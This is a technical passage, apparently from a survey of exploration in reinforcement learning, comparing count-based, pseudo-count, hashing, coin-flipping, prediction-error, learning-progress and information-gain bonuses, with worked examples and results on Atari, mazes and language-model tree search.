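For H = 10 and ε = 0.4, the count limit is 10,000. At that limit, the leftover BEB bonus is 0.02 per step, or 0.2 over ten steps, which is half the tolerance. MBIE-EB needed about 11 million visits per pair in the previous section's example, which had the same maximum return and tolerance. BEB needs fewer visits partly because its target is easier, so the difference does not mean that it finds the true optimum a thousand times faster.

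In *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions*, Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet (2012) reported that the published proof contains errors, which they had discussed with Kolter and Ng and called rectifiable. They also pointed out that the original analysis covers only finite horizons and relies on the rule that stops belief updates.

### Why faster rates lose the stronger guarantee

Kolter and Ng's second theorem covers any algorithm whose bonus never exceeds β/nᵖ, for a constant β and a power p greater than 1/2. For every such bonus, there is an environment and a loss ε₀ such that, with probability greater than 0.15, the agent falls short of optimal by more than ε₀ on an unlimited number of steps. These algorithms, including BEB, therefore lack the PAC-MDP guarantee, which limits the number of bad steps in every environment. Kolter and Ng note that Bayes-optimal exploration lacks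 it too.

The proof uses a bandit much like the earlier example. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and the other gives a known reward slightly below 3/4. As the agent tries the uncertain action, the bonus shrinks faster than the standard error, until it is too small to offset an ordinary run of bad luck. A bonus of 1/n reaches that point after 22 tries, when there is about a 16% chance that the uncertain action's average plus bonus is more than 0.045 below its true mean. If that happens and the known reward is 0.045 below that mean, the agent switches to the known action and never goes back.

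Kolter and Ng describe this as a fairly extreme case that causes relatively little loss. For a bonus of β/n, the loss in their construction is about 0.047/β per step, so doubling the weight β halves the loss. A designer who chooses a tolerance in advance can make the weight large enough for a 1/n bonus to work up to a fixed count. With a weight of 100, for example, 100/n is larger than 1/√n at every count below 10,000. But the bonus then starts at 100 instead of 1, so the agent explores much more heavily at first.

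Kolter and Ng prove only that a bonus that shrinks as any faster power of the count loses the PAC-MDP guarantee. They do not prove that 1/√n earns the most reward, or that it is safe at any weight an experimenter might choose. The theorem is sometimes overstated, as when *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites it for the claim that the inverse square root is "provably optimal". Kawaguchi gives up the PAC-MDP guarantee so that the agent behaves acceptably within a short time, and instead bounds the agent's error at every point in learning and its average loss.

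A mistake is also permanent only if nothing makes the bonus grow again. UCB1 avoids permanent mistakes because the ln t in its bonus makes the bonus for a neglected action grow until the agent tries that action again. Dyna-Q+ (1990), an older algorithm, bases its bonus on how recently the agent visited a state instead of how often, so its bonus can also grow and lead the agent back.

Kolter and Ng tested BEB against MBIE-EB on the five-state chain that Kawaguchi later used. The agent's action had the opposite of its intended effect 20% of the time. They tried a wide range of weights, and 2.5 was best for both algorithms. Averaged over 500 runs, BEB learned faster than MBIE-EB, and settling on a bad policy wasn't a serious problem. With H set to 6, the theorem requires a weight of 2H² = 72, which was far too large to be practical. Kolter and Ng caution that such a small test is not a rigorous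 evaluation.

The prior also affected how much BEB explored. A weak prior made little difference, but a strong, wrong one hurt performance. If the prior contributes 25 imaginary counts for each state-action pair, a bonus weight of 2.5 gives a first bonus of only 0.096, compared with nearly 2.5 under a very weak prior. An agent with a strong, wrong prior therefore starts with a poor model of its environment and has little incentive to correct it.

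### The 2016 comparison on 60 Atari games

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* includes a larger test of decay rates, on 60 Atari games. States in these games rarely repeat exactly, so the agents used pseudo-counts, which are estimates of the visit count from a model that generalises across similar states. All of them learned with A3C, an algorithm that trains a policy from several copies of a game running in parallel. The experiment compared four variants:

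- no bonus
- a bonus of 1/√n
- a bonus of 1/n, as in BEB
- prediction gain, the increase in the log-probability that the model gives a state after seeing it once more

The researchers tuned the weight for each bonus separately and arrived at 0.01 every time. They compared scores after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, rescaling each game so that the worst variant scored 0 and the best scored 1. Prediction gain did well early on but had lost its advantage by 50 million frames. By 200 million, the 1/√n bonus was ahead of both prediction gain and no bonus, while the 1/n bonus did poorly. The researchers guessed that the 1/n bonus drops too abruptly, but said more experiments were needed.

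The formulas make this guess plausible. The 1/√n version adds 0.01 to the count to avoid dividing by zero, and the paper describes the other bonuses as analogous, so the adjusted count is 0.01 for a state that the model treats as entirely new. The table gives each bonus's approximate size before weighting.

| Adjusted count | 1/√n | 1/n | Prediction gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 4.6 |
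| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

After weighting, the 1/n bonus for a new state is 1. The experiment clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, so this bonus equals the largest task reward the agent could receive in one step. The bonus falls to 0.01 once the count reaches 1. Prediction gain and 1/n are almost equal at high counts and differ mainly over the first few visits, so the long-run rate alone cannot explain why prediction gain did better.

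The experiment does not show that the 1/n agents failed in the way Kolter and Ng's theorem describes, because no one checked whether they had permanently abandoned good actions. With equal weights, the 1/n bonus is also smaller than the 1/√n bonus at every count above 1, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the decay rate from the effect of the bonus's size. The result is from 2016 and covers one learning algorithm, so it gives little reason to expect the same ranking elsewhere. The general approach has continued into language-model training, where *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) relates its "historical exploration" method to count-based bonuses.

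### A bonus can vanish and still pay without limit

Over N visits to one state, a bonus of 1/√n pays a total of

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N,

which lies between 2√(N + 1) − 2 and 2√N. After 10,000 visits the total is about 199, and after a million it is about 1,999. It has no upper limit, but the average per visit falls from 0.02 to 0.002 and continues towards zero. A 1/n bonus also pays without limit, but much more slowly, with totals of about 9.8 and 14.4. The total stays finite only for powers above 1, such as 1/n², which never pays more than about 1.64.

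An agent with no task reward may need a bonus that does not fade. In *Composable Planning with Attributes*, the agents' only goal was to try the possible transitions in an environment about equally often. In Mazebase, which has few transitions, a 1/√n reward did worse than acting at random, probably because counts rise quickly in a small environment and the differences between rewards become too small to guide the agent. A smoothed version of √(t/n), where t is the total number of steps, did better than random. If the agent tries 100 transitions equally often, this reward stays at about 10 for each one, however long the agent runs. In StarCraft, which had at least 400,000 transitions, the 1/√n reward worked well, and the agent found more than 50 times as many transitions as it did by acting at random.

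An agent also collects more total bonus by spreading its visits over more states. Dividing N visits evenly among k states yields about 2√(kN), compared with 2√N for staying in one. Four states therefore yield twice as much as one, whether or not the agent can learn anything from them.

### More bonus for less information

Viteri and colleagues use this preference for variety in the earlier alarm example. At startup, the agent chooses either to inspect the machine, which leaves the display off, or to play with the display. The agent observes the display and the alarm in turn, and each observation is one of four labels, 0 to 3. An agent that inspects sees at most two labels other than 0 in the whole run. An agent that plays can keep the display switching at random between 2 and 3, while the silent alarm continues to give 0.

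The bonus for an observation is 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times its label has already appeared. Over H steps, inspecting yields a total bonus of at most 2√H + 2, while playing can always yield at least 2√(2H − 4) − 4. At H = 64 these limits are 18 and about 18.3, so playing yields more, and its advantage grows with H. Over 10,000 steps, inspecting yields at most 202, while playing typically yields about 337. Every policy that maximises the total bonus over 64 steps or more therefore skips the inspection, and the same may be true for shorter runs.

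A policy that skips the inspection cannot get the missing information by waiting, because the alarm may still ring later no matter how long it has been silent.

A faster decay wouldn't help. With a bonus of 1/(n + 1), inspection yields a total bonus of at most about 12 over 10,000 steps, while playing typically yields about 26. Like the slower-decaying bonus, this one is based on label counts, so it also favours the more varied display.

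Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent maximising a bonus for information gain about the alarm, over any finite number of steps, makes the opposite choice and inspects. Yet *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* concludes from Kolter and Ng's theorem that bonuses proportional to immediate information gain shrink too fast for a PAC-MDP guarantee. Whether a bonus rewards the right observations is therefore a separate question from whether it shrinks slowly enough for the guarantee.

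The alarm result applies to perfect maximisers of the bonus. A learning algorithm that restarts the machine many times might try the inspection while learning and record the answer, even if its final policy never inspects.

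## Estimating counts when states rarely repeat

The count bonuses described so far shrink only when the agent revisits a state, which almost never happens when it observes images or text. Two video game frames that differ by a single pixel are different states, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-word passages. If the agent counts only exact repeats, nearly every state has n = 1, and the bonus stays at its starting value throughout training.

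The proofs that the bonus decays are still correct, but they have no practical effect when states rarely repeat. MBIE-EB's limit on mistakes grows with the number of states, so with 10⁹⁴ states it allows more mistakes than any agent could make in its lifetime. The bonus is also the same everywhere, so it gives the agent no direction. A useful count therefore has to rise when the agent visits a similar state, and the designer has to decide, directly or through a model, which states are similar.

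### A count from a density model

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* derives its pseudo-count from a density model, which gives each state a probability based on the states seen so far. Let ρ be the probability the model gives a state now, and ρ′ the probability it would give after one more sighting of that state. If the model simply recorded frequencies, N sightings in n steps would give ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1). The method makes any density model fit this pattern, with two unknowns, N̂ and n̂, in place of the real counts:

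ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

The first equation gives N̂ = ρn̂. Substituting this into the second gives n̂ = (1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ), and so

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

The more one extra sighting of a state changes the model, the larger the denominator and the lower the pseudo-count. A state the model has already learned well gets a high pseudo-count because another sighting changes almost nothing.

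As a check, suppose there are four possible labels and the model starts with one imaginary sighting of each. After three real sightings of a label in 16 steps, ρ = 4/20 = 0.2. One more sighting would raise this to ρ′ = 5/21, or about 0.238. The formula gives N̂ = 4, which is the three real sightings plus the imaginary one.

The pseudo-count is useful when the model generalises, but the model can generalise wrongly. Suppose each state is a room, A or B, with a red or green light, and the model treats room and colour as independent. The agent has seen room A with a red light 50 times and room B with a green light 50 times. The model then gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, including room A with a green light, which the agent has never seen. One sighting of that combination would raise its probability to about 0.255, so its pseudo-count is 37. Its bonus of 1/√N̂ is 0.16,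 when even a state seen once should get 1. After 5,000 sightings of each familiar state, the pseudo-count of the unseen one is about 3,750, and the agent has almost no incentive to look for it.

### When the pseudo-count follows the true count

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* proves that the ratio N̂/N settles at a fixed number for each state under these conditions:

- The share of time that the agent spends in each state converges to a limit.
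- The model's probability for a state becomes proportional to that state's actual share of visits.
- The amount by which one more sighting raises the model's probability becomes proportional to the amount by which it raises the actual frequency.

For a model that records frequencies and adds a fixed number of imaginary sightings, the ratio approaches 1 for every state that keeps a positive share of the visits. In the two-room example, the ratio is 0.75 for the two familiar states, so their bonus is about 15% too large but still shrinks as 1/√n.

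This preserves the decay guarantee for places the agent visits regularly. But exploration mostly concerns places the agent hardly visits. Their share of visits may go to zero, and in that case the ratio of pseudo-count to true count need not approach 1. In one example from the paper's appendix, the true count grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps, while the model's imaginary sightings grow as the square root, so the pseudo-count grows at the same rate as the imaginary sightings.

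The third condition concerns how fast the model learns. The paper gives the example of a model that moves its probabilities towards each new observation by a step of size n^(−2/3), where n is the total number of observations. The probabilities converge to the right values, but each observation moves them too far. After a million observations, a state that accounts for a tenth of them has a true count of 100,000 and a pseudo-count of about 1,000. Its bonus is still falling, but it is ten times too large.

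The same formula gives a persistent bonus if the step size never shrinks. With a step size fixed at 0.001, the pseudo-count of that state levels off at about 100 and its bonus stays near 0.1. Researchers often train neural networks with a fixed learning rate, so the bonus from a neural density model may not be guaranteed to decay, even when the model's probabilities are roughly right.

One test of the pseudo-count used the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The density model, CTS, predicts each pixel from neighbouring ones. The chicken waited for 250,000 frames, walked upwards for 250,000, and then repeated both. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then rose roughly in line with the number of crossings. It also rose slightly while the chicken waited, because waiting at the start and reaching the far side look partly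 alike. By the end the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers, and their ratio differed from that of the true counts, so the bonus misjudged how novel one place was relative to the other.

The approximate counts were still good enough to guide exploration. Montezuma's Revenge is a game with very sparse rewards, and most published agents at the time scored close to zero on it. Within 50 million frames, an agent with the bonus learned to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

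### Counting with coin flips

To estimate counts, a density model has to output proper probabilities, raise a state's probability after every visit, and update exactly once per visit, which rules out training on batches. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) avoids all three requirements by training a network to predict coin flips.

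Each time the agent visits a state, the algorithm flips a fair coin and stores the state with a label of +1 or −1. The network learns to predict the label from the state, with the squared error as its loss. The labels follow no pattern, so the best prediction for a state with several conflicting labels is their mean. After one visit the mean is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After n visits with labels c₁ to cₙ, the expected square of the mean is

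E[(c₁ + … + cₙ)²]/n² = n/n² = 1/n.

Expanding the square gives n terms of the form cᵢ², each equal to 1, plus products of different labels, which average zero because the flips are independent. The square root of the network's squared output therefore estimates the 1/√n bonus directly.

One coin gives a poor estimate. After four visits, the squared mean of its flips should be 1/4, but it is 0 with probability 3/8, 1/4 with probability 1/2, and 1 with probability 1/8. Lobel and colleagues therefore flip many coins at each visit and average the squared means. With 100 coins, the typical error in the estimate of 1/n is about 14%.

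If the network output the exact mean for every state, the bonus would decay at the same rate as one based on true counts, but no real network does this. For a state very different from its training data, the output tends to be close to zero, which implies a very high count for the states the agent should seek out. Lobel and colleagues correct this by adding the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network, scaled so that an unfamiliar state starts with a count of about 1. They also train more often on states with low estimated counts.

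Imperfect training can also keep the bonus from decaying to zero. A network that trains on one label at a time at a fixed learning rate never settles on the mean, because each new label shifts its output slightly. For a single state and a step size of 0.01, the expected square of the output levels off at about 0.005, which corresponds to a count of 200 no matter how many more visits the agent makes.

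Lobel and colleagues checked their counts in a 42-by-42 grid that the agent saw only as images. After 100,000 steps, the coin-flipping network's bonuses were close to the true ones. PixelCNN, a neural density model, gave the same bonus to states visited once and states visited 25 times, although the correct bonuses were 1 and 0.2. More accurate counts did not always lead to more reward. In the deterministic version of the grid, the coin-flipping agent did about as well as one using random network distillation (covered later), and its advantage became clearer only when the researchers replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones. On the standard version of Montezuma's Revenge, all the exploration bonuses they tested performed similarly, including PixelCNN's.

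### Hashing and the choice of what to merge

In *#Exploration*, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) kept exact counts of short codes instead of states. Their simplest method, SimHash, projects the state onto k random directions and records only the sign of each result. This gives a k-bit code, which similar states tend to share. The bonus is β/√n, where n is the number of times the code has appeared.

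Because n is a true count, the bonus for each code shrinks at exactly the standard rate. Whether this helps depends on which states share a code. With k = 16 there are only 65,536 codes, so the agent may get little bonus for a place it has never visited because it has already visited other states with the same code. With a large k, codes rarely repeat, which is the same problem as counting the states directly. The table gives average scores after 50 million steps.

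| Bits in the code | Frostbite | Venture |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,869 | 121 |
| 16 | 3,326 | 0 |
| 64 | 4,029 | 218 |
| 128 | 3,932 | 142 |
| 256 | 4,683 | 263 |
| 512 | 1,117 | 306 |

In Frostbite, the 512-bit code picked up trivial details of the image, so every state seemed new, and the agent scored less than half as much as one with no bonus. Tang and colleagues had lowered the bonus weight for longer codes to keep the average bonus about the same, so larger bonuses alone do not explain the low score. In Venture, 512 bits gave the best result and 16 bits the worst, so the best code length depends on the game.

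A code can also separate states by a detail that is real but irrelevant. For Montezuma's Revenge, Tang and colleagues designed a code by hand from the agent's position, the room number and a few other facts, and the agent scored 5,661. When they added the positions of the enemies in the first two rooms, the score fell to 1,672. Each new arrangement of enemies gave a fresh bonus, so the agent stayed at a safe distance and watched them move instead of entering other rooms. With random numbers in place of the enemy positions, the agent scored 3,112. The random numbers probably did less harm because they raise the bonus equally wherever the agent is, whereas moving enemies make some rooms more rewarding than others.

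### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Tao, François-Lavet and Pineau (2020), in *Novelty Search in Representational Space for Sample Efficient Exploration*, measured a state's novelty by distance instead of by counting visits. Their agent learns an encoder, a neural network that turns each observation into a point in a low-dimensional space. Training places states close together if the agent can move quickly between them. The bonus for a state is the average distance from its point to the k nearest points in the agent's history, with k = 5 in the experiments.

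They prove that this bonus goes to zero for every state. Once the agent has visited a state more than k times, its k nearest neighbours are copies of itself, at a distance of zero. The proof needs these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The encoder always gives the same state the same point.
- The agent seeks out the highest bonuses and, as a result, visits every state without limit.

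The bonus drops to exactly zero after a handful of visits, much faster than 1/√n. Those few visits may be enough in the deterministic environments that Tao and colleagues assume, where trying an action once reveals where it leads. With random rewards, losing the bonus after six visits brings back the earlier problem of giving up on a good action too soon.

The theorem also relies on exact repeats, which images lack. If no observation recurs, the bonus falls only as the agent's history fills the space around each point. A bad encoder can satisfy the theorem without any exploration by putting every state at the same point, which makes the bonus zero from the start. Tao and colleagues report a milder version of this problem, in which a space with very few dimensions sometimes loses information that the agent needs to explore the rest of the environment.

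Tao and colleagues also had to keep the bonus from fading too early with a good encoder. If the total size of the space is fixed, the points crowd together as the agent discovers new states, so new states earn smaller and smaller bonuses. The method therefore limits the distance between consecutive states and lets the whole space grow. It was tested mainly on small mazes, and finding neighbours requires more computation with every step the agent takes.

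### Counting lines of reasoning in language models

Text raises the same question of what to merge, since a language model can express one idea in many ways. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, studied this in Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds a tree of partial solutions and repeatedly chooses which branch to extend. The usual rule chooses using a version of UCB1, and each wording of an argument is a separate branch with its own visit count. In one of their examples, the search had visited a substitution argument 8 times. A rewording of that argument and a different argument had each been visited once, so they got the same bonus.

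Zhang and colleagues replace these counts with coin-flipping estimates. For each token (a word or piece of a word) that the language model generates, a single linear layer takes the model's hidden representation, the internal numbers it computes at that token, and estimates an inverse count. For each branch, the method keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest estimates, drops isolated ones, averages the rest, and uses the reciprocal of that average as the branch's pseudo-count. The branch's average value still depends on its real visits. The method also uses the inverse-count estimates to choose which solutions the model trains on, starting with the least familiar.

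A theorem in the paper compares separate and shared counts in an idealised bandit. If every inferior strategy has m equivalent wordings, UCB1 with separate counts has to rule out each wording separately, and its regret approaches m times what it would be with shared counts. The result assumes that the algorithm knows which actions are equivalent, and it applies to very long runs. In the experiments, a search had at most 128 iterations per problem at test time. With a gap of 0.2 between strategies, the number of tries of each inferior action under the theorem's formula would be about 243, which is more than the entire search allowed.

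The learned pseudo-counts only partly reflect shared meaning. Zhang and colleagues found correlations of 0.25 to 0.36 between the pseudo-counts and a standard measure of semantic similarity. A branch's nearest neighbour by pseudo-count was also its nearest by meaning in 24% to 29% of cases, compared with 14% by chance. Sixteen training updates on one branch raised the pseudo-counts of branches with the same reasoning by 5.5% and lowered those of branches with different reasoning by 3.2%.

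The linear layer may also treat too many different states as similar. Lobel and colleagues showed that a linear coin-flipping network records how much data lies along each direction of its input space. In the exact solution, the inverse counts of all stored tokens therefore sum to at most the number of dimensions. With 4,000 dimensions and 4 million tokens, the average inverse count is at most 0.001, equivalent to 1,000 visits, however varied the text is. The layer keeps learning across all the training problems, so a new argument could look familiar because the model has already written a lot.

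The method nevertheless improved average accuracy on five mathematics competitions and on seven question sets that the model answers by searching Wikipedia.

| Where the search used learned counts | Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | Maths, Qwen3-4B | Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | Questions, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 27.83 | 62.13 | 44.57 | 43.47 |
| Training only | 29.00 | 63.79 | 46.25 | 44.73 |
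| Training and testing | 32.79 | 66.50 | 46.83 | 45.18 |

The gains were larger in mathematics than on the questions. At the first fork, the search effectively divided its effort among about four branches in mathematics but fewer than two on the questions, and a shared count can help less when there are so few alternatives.

Most of the improvement in mathematics came from using the learned counts at test time, when Zhang and colleagues freeze the linear layer. A branch's pseudo-count then stays the same however often the search returns to it, so its bonus does not decay with visits. The test-time gain must therefore come from a fixed preference for reasoning that was unfamiliar during training, rather than from the theorem's mechanism of sharing the evidence of new visits among similar branches. This preference evidently helped in these short searches, but in a longer search it could keep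 leading back to an unfamiliar branch after its answers had proved poor.

Other recent methods use coin-flipping counts to change how the model trains, without a search tree. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) counts prompt-response pairs to encourage less familiar responses in models that learn from comparisons between responses gathered during training. It uses a coin-flipping network because density models would be impractical in that setting. MERCI, a 2026 method, rewards unfamiliar reasoning with a coin-flipping bonus. Zhang and colleagues used it as a baseline and found that it raised average mathematics accuracy without search from 21.63% to 23.50% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 51.96% to 53.83% for Qwen3-4B. With ordinary tree search at test time, its advantage over training without a bonus shrank to about half a percentage point.

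## Prediction-error bonuses and noise that cannot be learned

A coin-flipping network learns to predict random labels that the algorithm generates, and the bonus shrinks because those labels average out over repeated visits. A prediction-error bonus also uses a trained network, but this one predicts the agent's next observation, and the bonus is the size of its error. The error falls as the network learns, but where the next observation is partly random, the bonus stays high however often the agent visits.

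### Forward-model error

The most direct version uses a forward model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state s and action a. Each step works like this:

1. The forward model predicts the next state, f(s,a).
2. The agent takes action a, and the environment moves to the next state, s′.
3. The agent receives a bonus of (s′ − f(s,a))², summed over all the numbers that describe the state.
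4. The network trains on what happened, which usually improves its prediction for similar situations.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) starts from a more general bonus called surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the state the agent reached. Squared error corresponds to surprisal when the model predicts a normal distribution with a fixed variance.

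Suppose that a single number describes the state. Let μ be the true average of the next state after a given action, and σ² its variance. The expected bonus is then

E[(s′ − f)²] = σ² + (μ − f)².

Expanding the square also gives a term 2(s′ − μ)(μ − f), but it averages to zero because s′ equals μ on average. Training can reduce the model error, (μ − f)², but not the variance σ², or irreducible noise, because σ² does not depend on the prediction f. If the prediction is the average of n earlier outcomes, the model error averages σ²/n, and the expected bonus is σ² + σ²/n.

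If a fair coin shows 0 or 1, the best prediction is 0.5. This is always off by 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however many flips the agent sees. The agent could instead track its uncertainty about the coin's bias. The table compares the squared error with this uncertainty for an agent that initially considers every bias equally likely and then sees equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

| Flips so far | Expected squared error when predicting the running average | Variance of the agent's belief about the bias |
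|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.275 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.2525 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000 | 0.2500 | 0.000025 |

The last column measures reducible uncertainty, which goes to zero. The squared error falls to zero in predictable states but stays at 0.25 for the coin, so it is a persistent bonus. In the earlier two-state example, the task state gave a reward of 0.1 per step. If the distracting state showed a fresh coin flip on every visit, its weighted bonus would average at least 0.25β, so any β above 0.4 would keep the agent there permanently.

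Noise that cannot be learned does harm when its size differs between states. Caron and colleagues point out that if the noise is equally large everywhere, differences in prediction error still mainly reflect what the model has yet to learn. The bonus left after learning is the same in every state, so it does not change which policy is best in a task that never ends.

Prediction error can also stay above zero without true randomness. Burda and colleagues note that this can happen when the learning algorithm is poor, the model is too simple for the environment, or the observations leave out relevant facts. For example, if a door opens on a timer that the agent cannot see, the agent will keep failing to predict when it opens.

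Even with a perfect model, a surprisal bonus draws the agent to the most random transitions, because the average surprisal of a transition then equals its entropy, a measure of its randomness. Viteri and colleagues prove that in their alarm environment, a surprisal bonus makes skipping the inspection optimal for every discount factor between 0 and 1.

### Predicting only what the agent controls

An agent that predicts pixels may stay interested in leaves moving in the wind, although the leaves have nothing to do with its task. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used this example to motivate the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which tries to ignore such details. It has three parts:

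- An encoder turns each observation into a short list of numbers, called features.
- An inverse model takes the features of two consecutive observations and predicts which action the agent took between them.
- A forward model takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features.

The bonus is the forward model's squared error, multiplied by a scaling factor. The encoder learns features that help identify the agent's actions, so it isn't trained to represent the leaves. The inverse model also prevents a trivial solution in which every observation has the same features, which would make the forward model's predictions perfect and the bonus zero.

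Pathak and colleagues tested this in a nine-room map based on the game Doom. The agent started 270 steps from the goal, and white noise replaced 40% of its view. The ICM agent still got a perfect score. An agent with a pixel-prediction bonus did much worse, although it had solved the same task without the noise.

"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" concluded that the agent would receive no bonus for reaching inherently unpredictable states. That holds only if the noise is unrelated to the agent's actions. Suppose the agent has a remote control that switches a television to a random channel. To infer whether the agent pressed the button, the inverse model has to compare the pictures before and after. The encoder processes each observation separately, so its features have to include which picture is showing. The forward model receives the agent's action as input but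 cannot predict which channel will appear, so its error, and therefore the bonus, never goes away.

Pathak and colleagues wanted ICM's features to include things that affect the agent but are outside its control, such as another driver's car. But Burda and colleagues warn that inverse-dynamics features, the kind ICM learns, may miss important parts of the environment that the agent cannot immediately affect. The agent would then get no bonus for learning about them.

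### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Agents using inverse-dynamics features scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using features from a fixed, randomly initialised network did so in 70%. Noise did not cause visible problems in the games, so the researchers built an environment where it would.

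The experiment used a 3D maze with nine rooms. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Without a bonus, it did not find the goal in any trial. With a prediction-error bonus, it usually learned to reach the goal every time.

Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both types of features, though agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently if training continued long enough. The paper presents these results as learning curves without final scores, so the size of the delay is hard to state precisely.

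The occasional successes are consistent with the bound on how much a leftover bonus can change the ranking of policies. The bonus for changing channels persists, but it changes the agent's final behaviour only if it outweighs the reward for reaching the goal. Even if the goal reward is larger, the agent can spend much of its training in front of the television before it discovers the goal.

### Ensemble disagreement

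One way to measure reducible uncertainty is to train several forward models on the same experience from different starting weights and use the variance of their predictions as the bonus. In unfamiliar states the predictions differ, so the bonus is high. If the outcome is a fair coin flip, every model learns to predict 0.5. Each model still has a squared error of 0.25, but their predictions match, so the bonus goes to zero. *CIG* (2026) gives this as the reason that disagreement approximates reducible uncertainty, while random transitions can still inflate ICM's bonus.

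The argument assumes that the networks settle on the correct average, but a fixed learning rate prevents this, as it did for the coin-flipping counts. If each network moves 1% of the way towards each new coin flip and the networks receive the flips in different orders, the variance between them levels off at about 0.0013. The bonus therefore persists, but at only about 1/200 of the squared error. Conversely, if all the networks make the same wrong prediction about a region before they have much data from it, the agent gets no bonus for going there to correct the error.

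### Learning progress

Another approach is to reward the agent when its model's predictions improve. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this as the first proposed solution to the noisy-television problem and traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. If the model cannot get better at predicting coin flips, the agent should get no reward for watching them.

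A single observation can suggest progress where there is none. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for a fair coin and the coin shows 1, giving a squared error of 0.25. If a training update moves the prediction to 0.55, the error on the same flip falls to about 0.20. The model seems to have improved, but its expected error on the next flip has risen from 0.25 to 0.2525. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) found that a learning-progress bonus with a single-sample baseline gave spurious reward in random cells of a grid, and that the agent could do worse than one moving at random.

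Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, address this with a second network, which learns how large the forward model's errors were before its latest update. Their method is called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). For each new observation, the bonus is

expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model.

For a coin that the model has learned, the two terms are equal on average, so the bonus averages zero, though individual bonuses can still be positive or negative.

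Hou and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this bonus is at least a constant times the information gained and that, under certain conditions, it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They call the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the theorem gives only a lower limit on the bonus, so a larger bonus does not necessarily mean the agent learned more. The theorem also averages errors over all the models the agent considered possible, while the algorithm averages the recent errors of one network.

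In one test, Hou and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. One starting image always led to an identical image, and another led to a random digit. The LPM bonus fell to zero for both after about 150 steps. They also tested AMA, the method from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, which predicts how noisy each outcome will be and subtracts this estimate from the squared error. Its bonus took about 400 steps to fall to zero and favoured the random transition during that time.

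They also tested the bonuses in Mountain Car, with an extra control that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The table shows the share of 100 regions that agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
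| Error minus estimated noise (AMA) | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

The remote-control argument predicts the inverse-dynamics result, because the agent can trigger the noise itself. The advantage of learning progress over the ensemble is less certain. Their coverage with noise differed by six percentage points, while LPM's results varied by about 15 points between runs. Without noise, the ensemble covered more of the environment. Any agent that uses the extra control also loses some coverage, because the car cannot move while the control is on.

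A learning-progress bonus can also rise again because the agent has found more to learn. In Montezuma's Revenge, the LPM bonus faded as the agent ran out of things to learn, then jumped after about 20 million steps when the agent entered a new area.

### Information gain

Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Before acting, the agent can calculate the expected information gain:

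entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

The averages are over all the models the agent considers possible, weighted by how plausible it finds them. An agent that knows nothing about a coin's bias gives the next flip a 50% chance of showing 1, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The flip's entropy under each possible bias averages 0.72 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.28 bits. After 100 flips split evenly between 0 and 1, the average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but nearly all the plausible biases are close to 50%, so the expected gain is only 0.007 bits.

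Hou and colleagues note that estimating information gain on images takes a lot of computation. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) treats information gain as the ideal bonus and tests how closely more practical prediction-based bonuses can approximate it.

Viteri and colleagues prove that a policy that explores strictly better than another always has a higher total information gain, without discounting, when there are finitely many possible environments and the agent gives each a positive prior probability. They count one policy as exploring strictly better than another if its experience can be used to reproduce what the other would have observed, but not the reverse.

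### When an information-gain bonus provably fades

Caron and colleagues' proof that the information-gain bonus goes to zero, mentioned earlier, rests on these assumptions:

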